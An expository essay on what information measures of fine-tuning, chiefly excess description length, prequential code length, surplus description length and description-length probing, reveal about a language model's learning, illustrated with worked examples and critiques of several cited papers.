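# What Information Measures of Fine-Tuning Can and Cannot Tell Us About a Model's Representations and Understanding

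## Fine-tuning, prediction loss and code length

Fine-tuning takes a neural network already trained on a large body of data and trains it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. Several measures express in bits what a language model gains from fine-tuning. The most developed is excess description length. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren et al., 2026) defines it by comparing the model's prediction errors on training examples when it first sees them with the finished model's errors on new examples. These measures take their unit and much of their reasoning from the theory of data compression, where a bit has an exact meaning. Applying that meaning to a neural network takes some care.

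A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, that scale the signals passing between its units. In pretraining, an optimiser sets the weights by working through a very large collection of text and, after each batch, adjusting them slightly to raise the probability of the tokens that did come next. Fine-tuning continues training from the pretrained weights on pairs of an input and a label, which is the output the trainers want. For example, if a city council wants to sort residents' letters among eight departments, the inputs are the letters and each letter's label is the department that should answer it.

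A network with enough weights can memorise its training letters, so a good score on them does not show that it will sort next week's post correctly. Researchers therefore keep some labelled letters from the same source out of training and use them as test data.

Fine-tuning may change every weight in the model, or it may freeze them all and train an adapter, a small set of added weights. The best-known adapter design, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million weights. A rank-8 adapter for it consists of a 4,096 by 8 matrix and an 8 by 4,096 matrix, which together hold 65,536 weights, or about 0.4 per cent as many. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

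### Why a loss is a code length

The optimiser needs a measure of error, and for language models this is nearly always the log loss, also known as cross-entropy loss. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct label:

loss = −log₂ p(label | input)

The loss is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. The loss on a correct label is 1 bit if the model assigns it probability 1/2, 3 bits at 1/8, almost 10 bits at 1/1,000, and about 0.0145 bits at 0.99. If a label has several tokens, its loss is the sum of the losses on those tokens. Training software usually uses natural logarithms, which give the loss in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

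The bits in the formula correspond to binary digits in a message. Suppose that before fine-tuning the model assigns probability 1/8 to each of the eight departments for every letter, so the formula gives 3 bits per letter. A clerk who wants to send the labels to a colleague who already has the letters can number the departments from 000 to 111 and use three binary digits per letter.

If the model gives one department a higher probability, the clerk can choose a shorter code word for it, but this leaves fewer strings for the other departments. The colleague must be able to tell where one code word ends and the next begins, so no code word may be the beginning of another. Choosing 0 for the roads department rules out every other string that starts with 0, which is half of all strings. A code word of three digits rules out an eighth. These fractions can add up to at most 1, and probabilities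 add up to 1, so a label with probability p can have a code word of about −log₂ p digits. When −log₂ p is not a whole number, coding many labels together keeps the excess to at most one bit for the entire sequence. The measures use only the code's length, so nobody has to build the code.

Entropy is the average code length under the best possible code. Suppose that half of all letters go to roads, a quarter to housing, an eighth to parks, a sixteenth to schools, and a sixty-fourth to each of the other four departments. The code that fits these frequencies uses 1 digit for roads, 2 for housing, 3 for parks, 4 for schools, and 6 for each of the others. Its average length is 2 bits per letter, which is the entropy of the labels. Using three digits for every department would waste one bit per letter. In general, if a code is based on a model's probabilities instead of the true frequencies, its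 average length is the entropy plus a penalty for the mismatch, which is zero only when the probabilities and frequencies agree.

A model that reads the letters can do better than the 2 bits per letter of the clerk, who ignores their contents, but on average it cannot go below the entropy that remains in the labels once the input is known. If two departments both deal with fallen trees and the council's staff assign such letters more or less at random, every model will continue to incur some loss on them. A loss of half a bit per letter may therefore come from a poor model of predictable labels or a perfect model of partly random ones, and we cannot tell which from the loss alone. Entropy is also a property of a distribution, whereas a loss is computed on a single label that occurred. As Donoway and colleagues point out, a sum of losses over a single dataset is best read as an estimate of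 an expected value, and it will vary with the examples drawn and their order.

### How to send a trained model without sending its weights

All this assumes that the sender and receiver hold the same model, which is a serious assumption when the model has learned from the labels that the receiver lacks. One way to avoid it is a two-part code, in which the sender transmits the weights and then uses the model to encode the labels. For neural networks, the first part is far too long. A million weights at 32 bits each take 32 million bits. Blier and Ollivier (2018) note in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* that this is about 200 times the number of bits needed to send the labels of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training images in ten classes, without a model.

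Prequential coding avoids the first part. Two people, Alice and Bob, start with identical copies of a model. Both have the letters, but only Alice has the labels. They agree beforehand on the training procedure, including the random seeds, so that the same data will produce the same weights in both copies. Alice encodes the first label using the probabilities that the untouched model assigns, and sends it to Bob, who decodes it using the same probabilities from his copy. Each then trains their copy on that letter and its label, so the copies remain identical and are now slightly better. Alice encodes the second label with the updated model, and they repeat the process to the end of the dataset.

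If the model gives the correct labels of the first four letters probabilities of 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/2, Alice sends 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7 bits, compared with 12 for a model that never learned. The 7-bit total is the prequential code length, which is the sum of the model's losses on the training labels, each measured before the model trains on that label. In practice, models train in batches, so the loss on every label in a batch is measured before the update on that batch. Further passes through the same data add nothing to the code length, because Bob already has the labels and can repeat those passes himself. He ends up with the same weights as Alice's trained model without her sending them.

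The loss on each label is added to the sum before the model trains on that label, so memorising the label afterwards cannot reduce its contribution. For this reason, *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) describes the losses in such a sum as, in effect, estimates of test loss, even though the labels come from the training data.

In fine-tuning, unlike training from scratch, Alice and Bob start with the pretrained model, which affects all the measures. Anything that pretraining has already made predictable takes few bits to send, and the total doesn't include what it took to produce the pretrained model.

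Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, proposed choosing among statistical models by the length of the data description each one permits, the principle now known as minimum description length. The first versions used two-part codes. Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, explains that with these, the same hypothesis can have a long description under one code and a short one under another, so the choice of model could depend on the code. Rissanen later moved to one-part codes.

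*Asymptotic Log-loss of Prequential Maximum Likelihood Codes* (Grünwald and de Rooij, 2005) reports that Rissanen and the statistician Philip Dawid arrived at the prequential code independently, and that Dawid presented it as a forecasting strategy rather than as a code. The name combines "predictive" and "sequential" and goes back to Dawid's *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984), whose subtitle includes "the prequential approach". Dawid wanted to judge forecasting methods fairly. His later tutorial, *Prequential Analysis*, compares the approach to cross-validation because no observation contributes to its own forecast.

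Blier and Ollivier applied the method to deep networks, which had seemed to have too many weights for any real compression. Their simplest test was MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. Sending the labels without a model takes 199,000 bits. A two-part code with uncompressed weights takes more than 8.6 million, and the best result from variational coding, an older technique that sends weights at limited precision, was about 22,000. The prequential code took 4,100 bits, roughly 0.07 per digit, with a network that classified 99.5 per cent of the test images correctly. On CIFAR-10, the labels took 166,000 bits without a model and 45,300 with the prequential code.

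The saving reflects a real relationship between the inputs and their labels. A network can fit randomly assigned labels perfectly on its training data, but Blier and Ollivier prove that no code, whatever model it uses, can be expected to shorten such labels appreciably. The total code length also depends on how the network learns, as well as on what it can do after training. One of their larger networks predicted new CIFAR-10 labels better than chance after about 1,000 images, but it took 5,000 for its total code length to fall below that of encoding the labels without a model, because its first predictions had been worse than uniform guesses.

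### Behaviour, representation and mechanism

Every loss is computed from the probabilities a network outputs. The network's behaviour is what it outputs for each input, which is distinct from how it computes that output. A network small enough to work through by hand can show the difference.

Suppose the network has two inputs, a and b, each either 0 or 1, and its task is to tell whether exactly one of them is 1. It has two hidden units. The first computes a + b, and the second computes a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative. The output score is the first unit's value minus twice the second's. A final step converts a score of 1 into a probability of 0.99 for "yes" and a score of 0 into a probability of 0.01. For the inputs 1 and 1, the units have the values 2 and 1, so the score is 0 and the network correctly gives "yes" a probability of only 0.01.

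A representation is the pattern of internal activity a network uses to encode information about its input. Here it is the pair of values in the two units, which records how many inputs are 1 but not which ones. A mechanism is the sequence of internal steps a network uses to turn an input into its output. Here the network counts the inputs that are 1, detects a count of two, and subtracts.

The network can be rewired so that its units compute a − b and b − a, again with 0 for negative results, and the score is the sum of the two results. It then compares its inputs instead of counting them.

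| Inputs a, b | Units when counting | Units when comparing | Score in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The two networks behave identically on every possible input and have the same loss, 0.0145 bits per correct label, but their representations differ. The comparing network separates the two middle rows and merges the first row with the last, while the counting network does the reverse. A network can also represent information that its mechanism doesn't use. For example, the comparing network encodes which input is 1, but its final sum doesn't use this. A language model has thousands of units in each of many layers, so nobody can identify its representations and mechanisms just by inspecting the connections, and finding them takes experiments.

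Much of the practical interest in these measures comes from two terms, elicitation and teaching, which also concern more than behaviour. Elicitation is fine-tuning that brings out a capability the model already had, and teaching is fine-tuning that gives it a capability it lacked. In Donoway and colleagues' example, acceptable replies to "What is 2 + 2?" include "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2". If a model can add but tends to reply with a description like "a simple addition problem", a few examples may be enough to show that the trainers want the number. Its ability to add was latent, meaning that it was present in the model but not shown in its responses to the task before fine-tuning. A model that cannot add would have to learn addition during fine-tuning.

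On a test that accepts only numbers as answers, both models may score zero before fine-tuning and well afterwards. The difference between the models matters for safety because someone with little data and computing power may be able to bring out a dangerous capability that is latent, whereas installing one that is absent takes more work. A real training run can also do both, teaching one part of a task while eliciting another.

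Whether a model already had a capability depends on what is inside it, and the two small networks showed that models with equal losses can differ inside. Yet Alice and Bob's exchange seems to suggest a closer link between losses and what is inside a model. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) note the oddity that every bit Alice sends encodes a label, but Bob ends up with all the weights, and with them the whole mechanism. He can reconstruct the weights because he has the content of the message, the starting model and the training procedure. A researcher who reports a code length has kept only the length of the message. How much can anyone infer about the inside of a model from measures computed from losses?

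## How the measures are computed

A fine-tuning run normally records everything that excess description length (EDL) requires, which is the loss on each training label before the model trains on it and the finished model's average loss on test data. Donoway and colleagues define it as

EDL = sum of the n pre-update losses − n × final test loss

The sum is the prequential code length, the number of bits Alice sends. The product is the number of bits she would expect to send for n new labels if she and Bob already had the finished model.

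Suppose that the council fine-tunes a model on eight letters, with these losses in bits:

| Letter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss before the update | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8.0 |
| Excess over 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.8 |

If the finished model has a test loss of 0.4 bits, eight new labels would take 3.2 bits, and EDL is 8.0 − 3.2 = 4.8 bits. The bottom row subtracts 0.4 from each loss before adding them up, which gives the same total. On a graph of the loss for each letter in order, the code length is the area under the curve, and EDL is the part of that area above a horizontal line at 0.4.

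Only the first pass through the data adds to the code length, but the test loss is measured at the end of training, after however many passes the trainers choose. If further passes over the same eight letters bring the test loss down to 0.3, EDL rises to 8.0 − 2.4 = 5.6 bits. If the model instead memorises the letters and its test loss climbs to 1.1, EDL is 8.0 − 8.8 = −0.8 bits. To maximise EDL on a limited dataset, Donoway and colleagues stop training when performance on held-out data peaks, before the model overfits.

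Dividing EDL by the number of examples, label tokens or trainable weights allows runs of different sizes to be compared. For the council's eight letters, EDL is 0.6 bits per example. If the council had used only the first four letters and ended with a test loss of 0.7, EDL would have been 5.7 − 2.8 = 2.9 bits, or about 0.73 per example. A plot of these per-example values against the number of training examples is called an information profile. Each point requires a separate, fully trained model, because the final test loss depends on how much data the model had.

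### Other baselines and other learners

EDL adapts an older measure with a different purpose. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, wanted to find out which of several representations makes a task easiest to learn. They freeze a pretrained network and train a probe, a small classifier, on its internal activity, using datasets of increasing size. Their surplus description length (SDL) is the area between the resulting loss curve and a baseline that the researcher chooses in advance:

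SDL = sum over i = 1, 2, 3, … of max(0, L(i) − ε)

Here L(i) is the expected loss on new data of a probe trained on i examples, and ε is the loss at which the researcher would call the task solved. If we treat the eight losses above as such a curve and set ε to 0.6, the excesses are 1.4, 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, then zero for the remaining letters, so SDL is 3.4 bits. The formula sums over infinitely many examples, but the sum stops growing once the loss reaches ε, provided that more data never makes the probe worse. Whitney and colleagues also give an idealised version whose baseline is the entropy of the labels given the inputs, but that entropy is seldom known. The sum is infinite if ε is below it, so they suggest training a large model on the raw inputs and using its loss on held-out data (the validation loss) as ε.

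They fixed the target because the total code length can rank representations differently as the dataset grows. In one task, probes labeled words by part of speech from the layers of ELMo, a language model from 2018. The lowest of its three layers gave the shortest code with 461 examples, but with 474,838 the middle layer did, and the lowest layer's code was about 1.75 times as long. On the small dataset, SDL with a target of 0.1 gave only lower bounds because no probe had reached the target, so it gave no grounds for choosing a layer from too little data.

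Donoway and colleagues object that the best achievable loss is usually unknown, and that SDL assumes effectively unlimited data, which fine-tuning rarely has. Researchers can compute EDL for a dataset of any size, but its baseline depends on where the run ended, so a run that ends at a high loss has less area above that baseline.

Whitney and colleagues' results on the MNIST digits show how much this can matter. One of their probes used the raw pixels, and another used the internal code of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and rebuild them. After training on 31,936 digits, the pixel probe had a validation loss of 0.10 nats and the autoencoder probe 0.13. With a target of 0.1, SDL was 1,837 nats for the pixels and more than 1,705 for the autoencoder, whose probe had not reached the target. Subtracting each probe's own final loss instead of the target, as EDL does, gives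 about 1,800 nats for the pixels and about 750 for the autoencoder. (The published losses are rounded, so each of these two figures could be off by about 160.) Most of the difference arises because the autoencoder probe was still at a higher loss, so it doesn't show that this probe had much less to learn.

Description-length probing uses the entire code length, with nothing subtracted. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) uses it to study how well a frozen network's representations encode a linguistic property. Alice and Bob both have the network's representations of every word in a text, and Alice also has the labels, such as parts of speech. She sends the first 0.1 per cent of the labels with a uniform code. They both train a probe on these, and she uses it to encode the labels up to 0.2 per cent of the dataset. They then train a new probe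 on everything sent so far, and continue in blocks that roughly double the data each time. If the representations have a clear structure with respect to the property, a probe trained on the first few blocks will learn it, and the later, much larger blocks will take few bits to send.

Voita and Titov wanted an alternative to accuracy, which can be high for the wrong reasons. As a control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained probes to predict it. On ELMo's lowest layer, the probe was 96.3 per cent accurate on the random tags and 93.7 per cent accurate on real parts of speech, but the code length was 302 kilobits for the random tags and only 173 for the parts of speech. Of the ten probe designs they tried on this layer, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but none gave them a shorter code. Code length also separated ELMo from a version with random weights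 above its word embeddings more clearly than accuracy did. For parts of speech on the middle layer, accuracy was 97.8 per cent with the trained weights and 95.7 per cent with the random ones, and the code lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits.

Voita and Titov checked these results with a variational code, which does send the probe's weights. On the middle layer, it gave 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random tags, compared with 96 and 515 from the block-by-block code in the same experiment. The variational method also removes units that the probe can do without. Of the 1,000 units in each of its two hidden layers, the probe for real tags kept 55 and 35, while the probe for random tags kept 272 and 260, so the longer code went with the larger probe in this experiment. The agreement between the two codes surprised them, because Blier and Ollivier had found variational codes much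 longer than prequential ones on images. Voita and Titov suggest that the earlier result may have been due to the particular variational method.

A probe's code length measures how easily a small classifier can learn a property from a network that stays fixed. Fine-tuning changes the network itself, so EDL reflects both what the initial representations made easy and how readily the optimiser could alter them. Whitney and colleagues and Voita and Titov train a fresh probe at each dataset size, often with many passes over the data. Donoway and colleagues take their losses from one continuous first pass, which takes far less compute for a large model. After a single pass, the model often hasn't learned all it could from the labels it has seen, so its later losses are higher and the code is longer. Code lengths from a training log and from repeated retraining are therefore not directly comparable,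 even for the same model and data.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* uses a less closely related measure that does not involve code length. It treats elicitation as fine-tuning under a tight limit on information, and estimates how few weights need training for a model to reach a given performance. These experiments give upper bounds. If training 100 weights is enough, the minimum is at most 100, but a failure with 50 may only mean that the researchers chose the wrong 50 or trained them badly. The number of weights also does not show how many bits training put into them.

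| Measure | What the researcher trains | What the researcher must supply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDL | The language model or an adapter | Training labels and a test set | Bits above the final test loss |
| SDL with a target loss | A probe on a frozen network | A target loss and enough data to reach it | Bits above the target, or a lower bound |
| Description-length probing | A probe on a frozen network | Labels for the property of interest | Bits for all the labels |
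| Number of trained weights | A small subset of the model's weights | A target performance | An upper bound on the weights needed |

### What the theorems establish

Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL is non-negative on average if no training update raises the model's expected loss on new data, a condition they call population monotonicity. On average, each pre-update loss equals the model's loss on new data at that point in training. Under this condition, the finished model's expected loss on new data is no higher than at any earlier point. Each of the n differences that add up to EDL is therefore zero or more on average, and so is their sum.

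The proof depends on this condition, but real training can violate it. A very high learning rate can make the loss oscillate, and training for too long can make the model memorise its data and do worse on new examples. A weaker condition is enough for the result, since average EDL is non-negative whenever the finished model's expected loss is no higher than the average expected loss during training, even if some updates made the model worse.

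A single run can still give a negative value by chance, and a small test set makes this more likely because the formula multiplies any error in the test loss by n. Suppose the losses on individual test examples have a standard deviation of 1 bit. With 100 test examples, the average loss is uncertain by about 0.1 bits, so with 10,000 training examples EDL is uncertain by about 1,000 bits. Increasing the test set to 10,000 examples reduces the uncertainty in EDL to about 100 bits.

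The comparison with SDL uses a version that covers the same n labels and has as its baseline L*, the lowest expected loss that any setting of the model's weights can achieve:

EDL = SDL − n × (final test loss − L*)

The finished model's true loss cannot be below L*, so EDL is at most SDL, apart from error in estimating the test loss. If L* for the council's letters is 0.25 bits, SDL is 8.0 − 2.0 = 6.0 bits, which is 1.2 bits more than the EDL of 4.8. A perfect model would save those 1.2 bits on eight letters compared with the finished one. SDL can be less than EDL when its target is looser than L*. With a target of 0.6, SDL was 3.4 bits.

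The abstract of the EDL paper states that EDL converges to SDL in the limit of infinite data. The proof shows this only for the per-example values, and only if the model's loss approaches L*. Suppose the gap between the per-example values shrinks as 1/√n. With a million examples, the gap is 0.001 bits, but the totals differ by 1,000 bits, and this difference grows with more data.

Online learning theory has a similar quantity called regret, which is the learner's total loss minus the loss of one fixed model on the same labels. If that fixed model is the finished one, regret differs from EDL only in using its loss on the training labels instead of its loss on test data. The difference matters when the model memorises, because EDL excludes any saving that comes only from remembering the training labels. For example, if the council's finished model has a loss of 0.05 bits on each of its eight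 training letters, regret is 8.0 − 0.4 = 7.6 bits, while EDL remains 4.8 bits.

### A cost of learning

The same reasoning that shows EDL to be non-negative on average also gives an exact expression for its expected value:

E[EDL] = n × (average loss along training − final loss)

Both losses are expected losses on new data, and the average is over n moments, one just before each new example. This identity is correct in the appendix of the EDL paper, but a version in the main text has a misprint in the last term.

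The gain from fine-tuning is the initial loss minus the final loss, which is the number of bits training saves on each new example. The initial loss enters the identity only as one of the n values in the average, so EDL and the gain can differ widely. Suppose a model starts with a loss of 10 bits per example and drops to 0 after the first of 1,000 training examples. Alice sends 10 bits for the first label and nothing for the other 999. The final loss is 0, so EDL is 10 bits. The gain is 10 bits on every later example, so the total saving is 10,000 bits over the next thousand examples and keeps growing for as long as anyone uses the model.

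Suppose that another model's loss also falls from 10 bits to 0, but steadily over all 1,000 examples. Its average loss is about 5 bits, so its EDL is about 5,000 bits. The two models have the same gain and may predict every new label equally well, but their EDLs differ by a factor of 500 because the second model took much longer to learn.

Donoway and colleagues use the identity to split the total improvement into two parts:

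initial loss − final loss = (initial loss − average loss) + EDL/n

If training never makes the model worse on average, the average loss is no higher than the initial loss, so EDL divided by n is a lower bound on the total improvement. A large EDL per example therefore implies a large gain, but a small one can occur with a large gain, a small gain or none. The paper instead calls EDL/n an upper bound on the improvement due to learning, and attributes the remainder to early training "before substantial learning occurs". This description does not fit the model that learned everything from one example. Its total improvement is 10 bits, of which EDL/n accounts for 0.01, so almost all of the learning appears in the remaining 9.99.

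In terms of Alice and Bob, EDL is the number of extra bits Alice should expect to send for n labels because she and Bob did not start with the finished model. She stops sending extra bits once learning ends. The ratio of EDL to the model's improvement is informative, and Donoway and colleagues use it in their account of elicitation, where they expect the ratio to be small. Computing it requires the initial loss as well as EDL.

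### One finished model, several values

EDL depends on how the model learns. Donoway and colleagues prove this by fitting a linear function with gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. They compare two runs, one with a tenth of the other's learning rate, which sets the size of these moves. The slower run has higher losses during its first pass, so its code length is greater. With enough training, both runs reach the same best weights and the same test loss, so the slower run has the larger EDL.

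With a lower learning rate, the losses on the council's eight letters might be 2.0, 1.9, 1.8, 1.6, 1.5, 1.3, 1.2 and 1.1, which add up to 12.4 bits. If further passes bring the test loss to 0.4, as in the original run, EDL is 12.4 − 3.2 = 9.2 bits instead of 4.8. In an extreme case, the learning rate is zero throughout the first pass and training proceeds normally on later passes. With an initial loss of 2.0 bits on every letter, the code length would be 16 bits and EDL 12.8, even though the model learned nothing while Alice was sending the labels. Batch size has a similar effect. If all eight letters are in one batch, the model isn't updated between them, and the code length is again 16 bits.

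A slow run has a larger EDL than a fast run only if it reaches the same test loss. Suppose the council stops the slow run after one pass, with a test loss of 1.05. EDL is then 12.4 − 8.4 = 4.0 bits, less than in the fast run, because the model has not finished learning. Without the final test loss, nobody can tell whether a low EDL comes from quick learning or from learning that stopped early.

Donoway and colleagues are not consistent about what a high value means. In the main text, they suggest that a higher learning rate may increase the code length by making the first predictions worse, but in their proof a lower rate increases it. Both can happen, since a low rate slows learning and an excessive one makes the model overshoot. Their open question about whether some training algorithms could maximise EDL "and thus learning efficiency" is harder to defend, because among runs that reach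 the same final loss on the same data, the one with the largest EDL used its labels least efficiently. They note in their appendix that, for a given test performance, a lower EDL indicates that the model needed fewer examples.

Donoway and colleagues call EDL "information absorbed", and say in a footnote that they mean predictive compression that depends on the algorithm, not information at the level of representations. This differs from the ordinary meaning of "absorbed", which implies that the model now contains the information. The two linear models can end with identical weights, and therefore contain exactly the same information, yet have different values of EDL. Donoway and colleagues call this dependence on the algorithm "not a defect but a feature", because training procedures differ in how efficiently they extract information from data. They advise researchers to keep the procedure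 fixed when comparing values or to vary it deliberately.

The reply defends EDL well as a measure of a training run, but it defends the name less well. Other researchers' names for the area above the final loss raise the same difficulty. Voita and Titov call it the cost of the model. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an estimate of the final model's description length, so a model counts as simple if it can be learned from few examples. On that reading, the slower linear run would produce a more complex model than the faster one, even though both have the same weights. Marty and colleagues acknowledge that the description length depends on the learning algorithm, which may already contain knowledge about the task.

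*From Entropy to Epiplexity* uses the area under the loss curve and above the final loss as a practical estimate of what it calls structural information, but its formal definition does not involve a training algorithm. The definition considers every program that can assign probabilities to the data within a set time limit. It selects the program that minimises the sum of the program's length and the expected code length of the data, and the length of that program is the epiplexity. This number depends on the time limit but not on the learning rate. Because nobody can search through all such programs, researchers have to estimate epiplexity from the loss curves of networks they train, and that estimate does depend on the choice of optimiser.

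Donoway and colleagues advise fixing the procedure, which makes comparisons between two datasets or two starting models cleaner, but not always fair. A learning rate that suits one model may be far too low for another, and the second model will then have a larger EDL for reasons unrelated to what it knew beforehand. Whitney and colleagues, whose SDL also depends on the learner, suggest combining several learning algorithms. For fine-tuning, a simpler check is to repeat the comparison at several learning rates and see whether the order of the models changes.

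## What the bits count

Fine-tuning on the council's letters involves three quantities measured in bits. Label bits are the bits Alice sends to tell Bob the labels. Rule bits are the reduction in a learner's uncertainty about which rule connects letters to departments. Stored bits are the information the finished weights contain about the training labels. EDL is a difference between two amounts of label bits, but Donoway and colleagues also describe it as information about the rule and as information written into the model's parameters. The three quantities are sometimes equal but can differ greatly.

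### Can one label carry many bits about the rule?

Donoway and colleagues say that a yes-or-no label can give a learner more than one bit, and they call the opposite view a common confusion. If a learner is considering m possible rules and a label eliminates all but one, they argue, the label has provided log₂ m bits about the rule, even if the label's own entropy is small. They use this to explain how a single example can bring out a latent capability.

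Suppose that the council wants to mark letters as urgent or not urgent, and that a learner is considering 1,024 equally likely rules. For one particular letter, a single rule predicts "urgent" and the other 1,023 predict "not urgent". If the label turns out to be "urgent", only one rule survives, and the learner's uncertainty falls from 10 bits to zero. A yes-or-no label can therefore remove 10 bits of uncertainty. But the learner gave this label a probability of 1/1,024, so Alice needed 10 bits to send it. In the other 1,023 cases out of 1,024, the label is "not urgent", which eliminates one rule and removes about 0.0014 bits. The average is

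(1/1,024) × 10 + (1,023/1,024) × 0.0014 ≈ 0.011 bits

This is also the entropy of the label. The average reduction in uncertainty about one thing from observing another is called mutual information, and it is the same in both directions:

I(label; rule) = H(rule) − H(rule | label) = H(label) − H(label | rule)

Here H is entropy, and the vertical bar means "once we know". The last term cannot be negative, so the expected information about the rule cannot exceed the label's entropy, which is at most one bit for a yes-or-no label. Donoway and colleagues mistakenly write that this mutual information can be as large as log₂ m even when the label's entropy is small. A yes-or-no label is most informative when the rules split evenly on it, and finding one rule among 1,024 takes ten such labels.

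Their formal proposition has a related problem. It assumes that exactly one of the m rules predicts the observed label, and that the rules are spread evenly over the k possible labels, with m/k rules predicting each one. Together, these assumptions give m/k = 1, so there are as many labels as rules. With yes-or-no labels there would be only two rules, and one label would remove one bit. To remove 10 bits this way, the council would need 1,024 departments, and each label would take 10 bits to send.

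According to the proposition, without the even spread, one example can contribute at most log₂ k or log₂ m bits to EDL, whichever is smaller. This limit holds on average, but a single example can exceed it. The rare "urgent" label contributes 10 bits, although log₂ k is 1 when there are two labels. The proposition also gives the improvement in generalisation as log₂ m bits. But if the learner starts by averaging over the rules, knowing the rule can save at most one bit per new letter on average, because the learner's expected loss on a yes-or-no label is already at most one bit.

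A single example could supply 10 bits every time if a teacher who knew the rule chose the letter. Suppose each rule has a letter that only it marks as urgent. The teacher could then identify the rule by picking that letter. The information would lie in the teacher's choice, whereas Donoway and colleagues assume that the examples are a random sample.

Their account of elicitation does not depend on the mistaken claim. If pretraining has left only two plausible rules, such as answering a sum with a number or with a description, choosing between them takes only one bit. One example is therefore enough, and the choice can improve every later answer.

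### Memorised coin flips

Now suppose that a clerk marks 1,000 letters as urgent or not urgent by tossing a fair coin. There is no rule to learn, but a large enough network can memorise the results. Harutyunyan, Reing and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights*, measure this kind of storage as the mutual information between the final weights and the training labels, given the inputs. For two possible labels, they prove that

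H(r) ≥ H(label | input) − (stored bits)/n

where r is the expected error rate on the training data and H(r) is the entropy of an event with probability r. If the network makes no errors on the 1,000 coin flips, H(r) is zero, so the weights must store at least one bit per label, or 1,000 bits in total. They cannot store more than this about the labels, because the labels contain only 1,000 bits. A network that gets 11 per cent of them wrong must still store about 500 bits.

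EDL, by contrast, can be zero or negative. Alice cannot predict the coin, so if the model gives both labels equal probabilities on the first pass, she sends 1,000 bits, one per label. New letters come with new coin flips, so the finished model's test loss is at least one bit per label on average. If it still gives both labels equal probabilities on new letters, EDL is 1,000 − 1,000 = 0. But memorising may have made it overconfident. If it gives about 85 per cent probability to one label on every new letter and is right half the time, its test loss is about 1.5 bits per label, and EDL is about 1,000 − 1,500 = −500 bits.

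Donoway and colleagues state without qualification that expected EDL is zero for random labels. Their argument works for a model that keeps assigning equal probability to all the labels. It rules out negative values using their theorem that EDL is non-negative on average, but memorisation can violate the theorem's condition. They also report that EDL fell to near zero when they randomly permuted the labels in experiments for a companion paper.

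The table compares the coin flips with 1,000 labels that follow one of the 1,024 rules. For the rule-based labels, the learner starts by treating all the rules as equally likely, predicts by averaging over those not yet eliminated, and has identified the correct one by the end.

| What the model does | Label bits | Rule bits | Stored bits | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorises coin flips, stays unsure about new letters | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
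| Memorises coin flips, becomes overconfident | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | −500 |
| Learns one of 1,024 possible rules | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

All four quantities agree in the last row, which may be why they are easy to mistake for a single quantity. But the 10 stored bits assume that any of the 1,024 rules could have been correct. If only one rule had been possible, anyone who knew it could work out the labels from the letters, and the weights would add no information about the labels. Harutyunyan and colleagues' measure would be zero, however much the network had to learn.

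### How much an adapter can store

A model trained on ordinary text improves both by storing examples and by learning the language, and the two are hard to separate. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training models on tokens drawn independently and uniformly at random, so that no sequence helps to predict another. If the trained model can encode a sequence in fewer bits than the sequence's entropy, it must have stored information about that sequence. They estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight for GPT-style models. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

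Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, applied this design to adapters on frozen models. Each sequence had 64 random tokens from a list of 2,048, so it carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits. After training, they subtracted each sequence's code length under the adapted model from 704, counted negative results as zero, and added up the results. They repeated this with larger training sets until the total stopped growing. An adapter with 197,000 weights stored 620,000 bits when trained on 2,048 sequences, the same amount with 4,096, and 653,000 bits with 8,192, although the largest set carried 5.8 million bits. On new random sequences, the difference was less than 0.25 bits per sequence, so what the adapters had stored was specific to the training sequences.

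On a small model with 2.2 million weights, the rank-16 adapter, which has 197,000 weights, stored 3.40 bits per trainable weight after longer training, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. A rank-1 adapter stored 2.39. Adapters with about 37,000 weights stored 3.06 bits per weight when placed on the MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately, but 2.03 when placed on the attention layers, which bring in information from other positions. Rank-1 adapters on two larger pretrained models stored between 2.0 and 2.5. Most of these amounts were still rising slowly when training stopped, so Tan and colleagues treat them as lower bounds. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.78 bits per weight for its own transformers on random labels, so the figure depends heavily on the set-up.

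An adapter can store this much without useful representations in the frozen model. Tan and colleagues tested an adapter on a model with random weights and on a pretrained model of the same design. It initially stored 0.71 bits per weight on the random model and 2.80 on the pretrained one, but the random model's output scores were so small that no token could receive a probability above about 2 per cent. When the researchers added one trainable number to rescale the scores, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per weight on the random model and 2.96 on the pretrained one.

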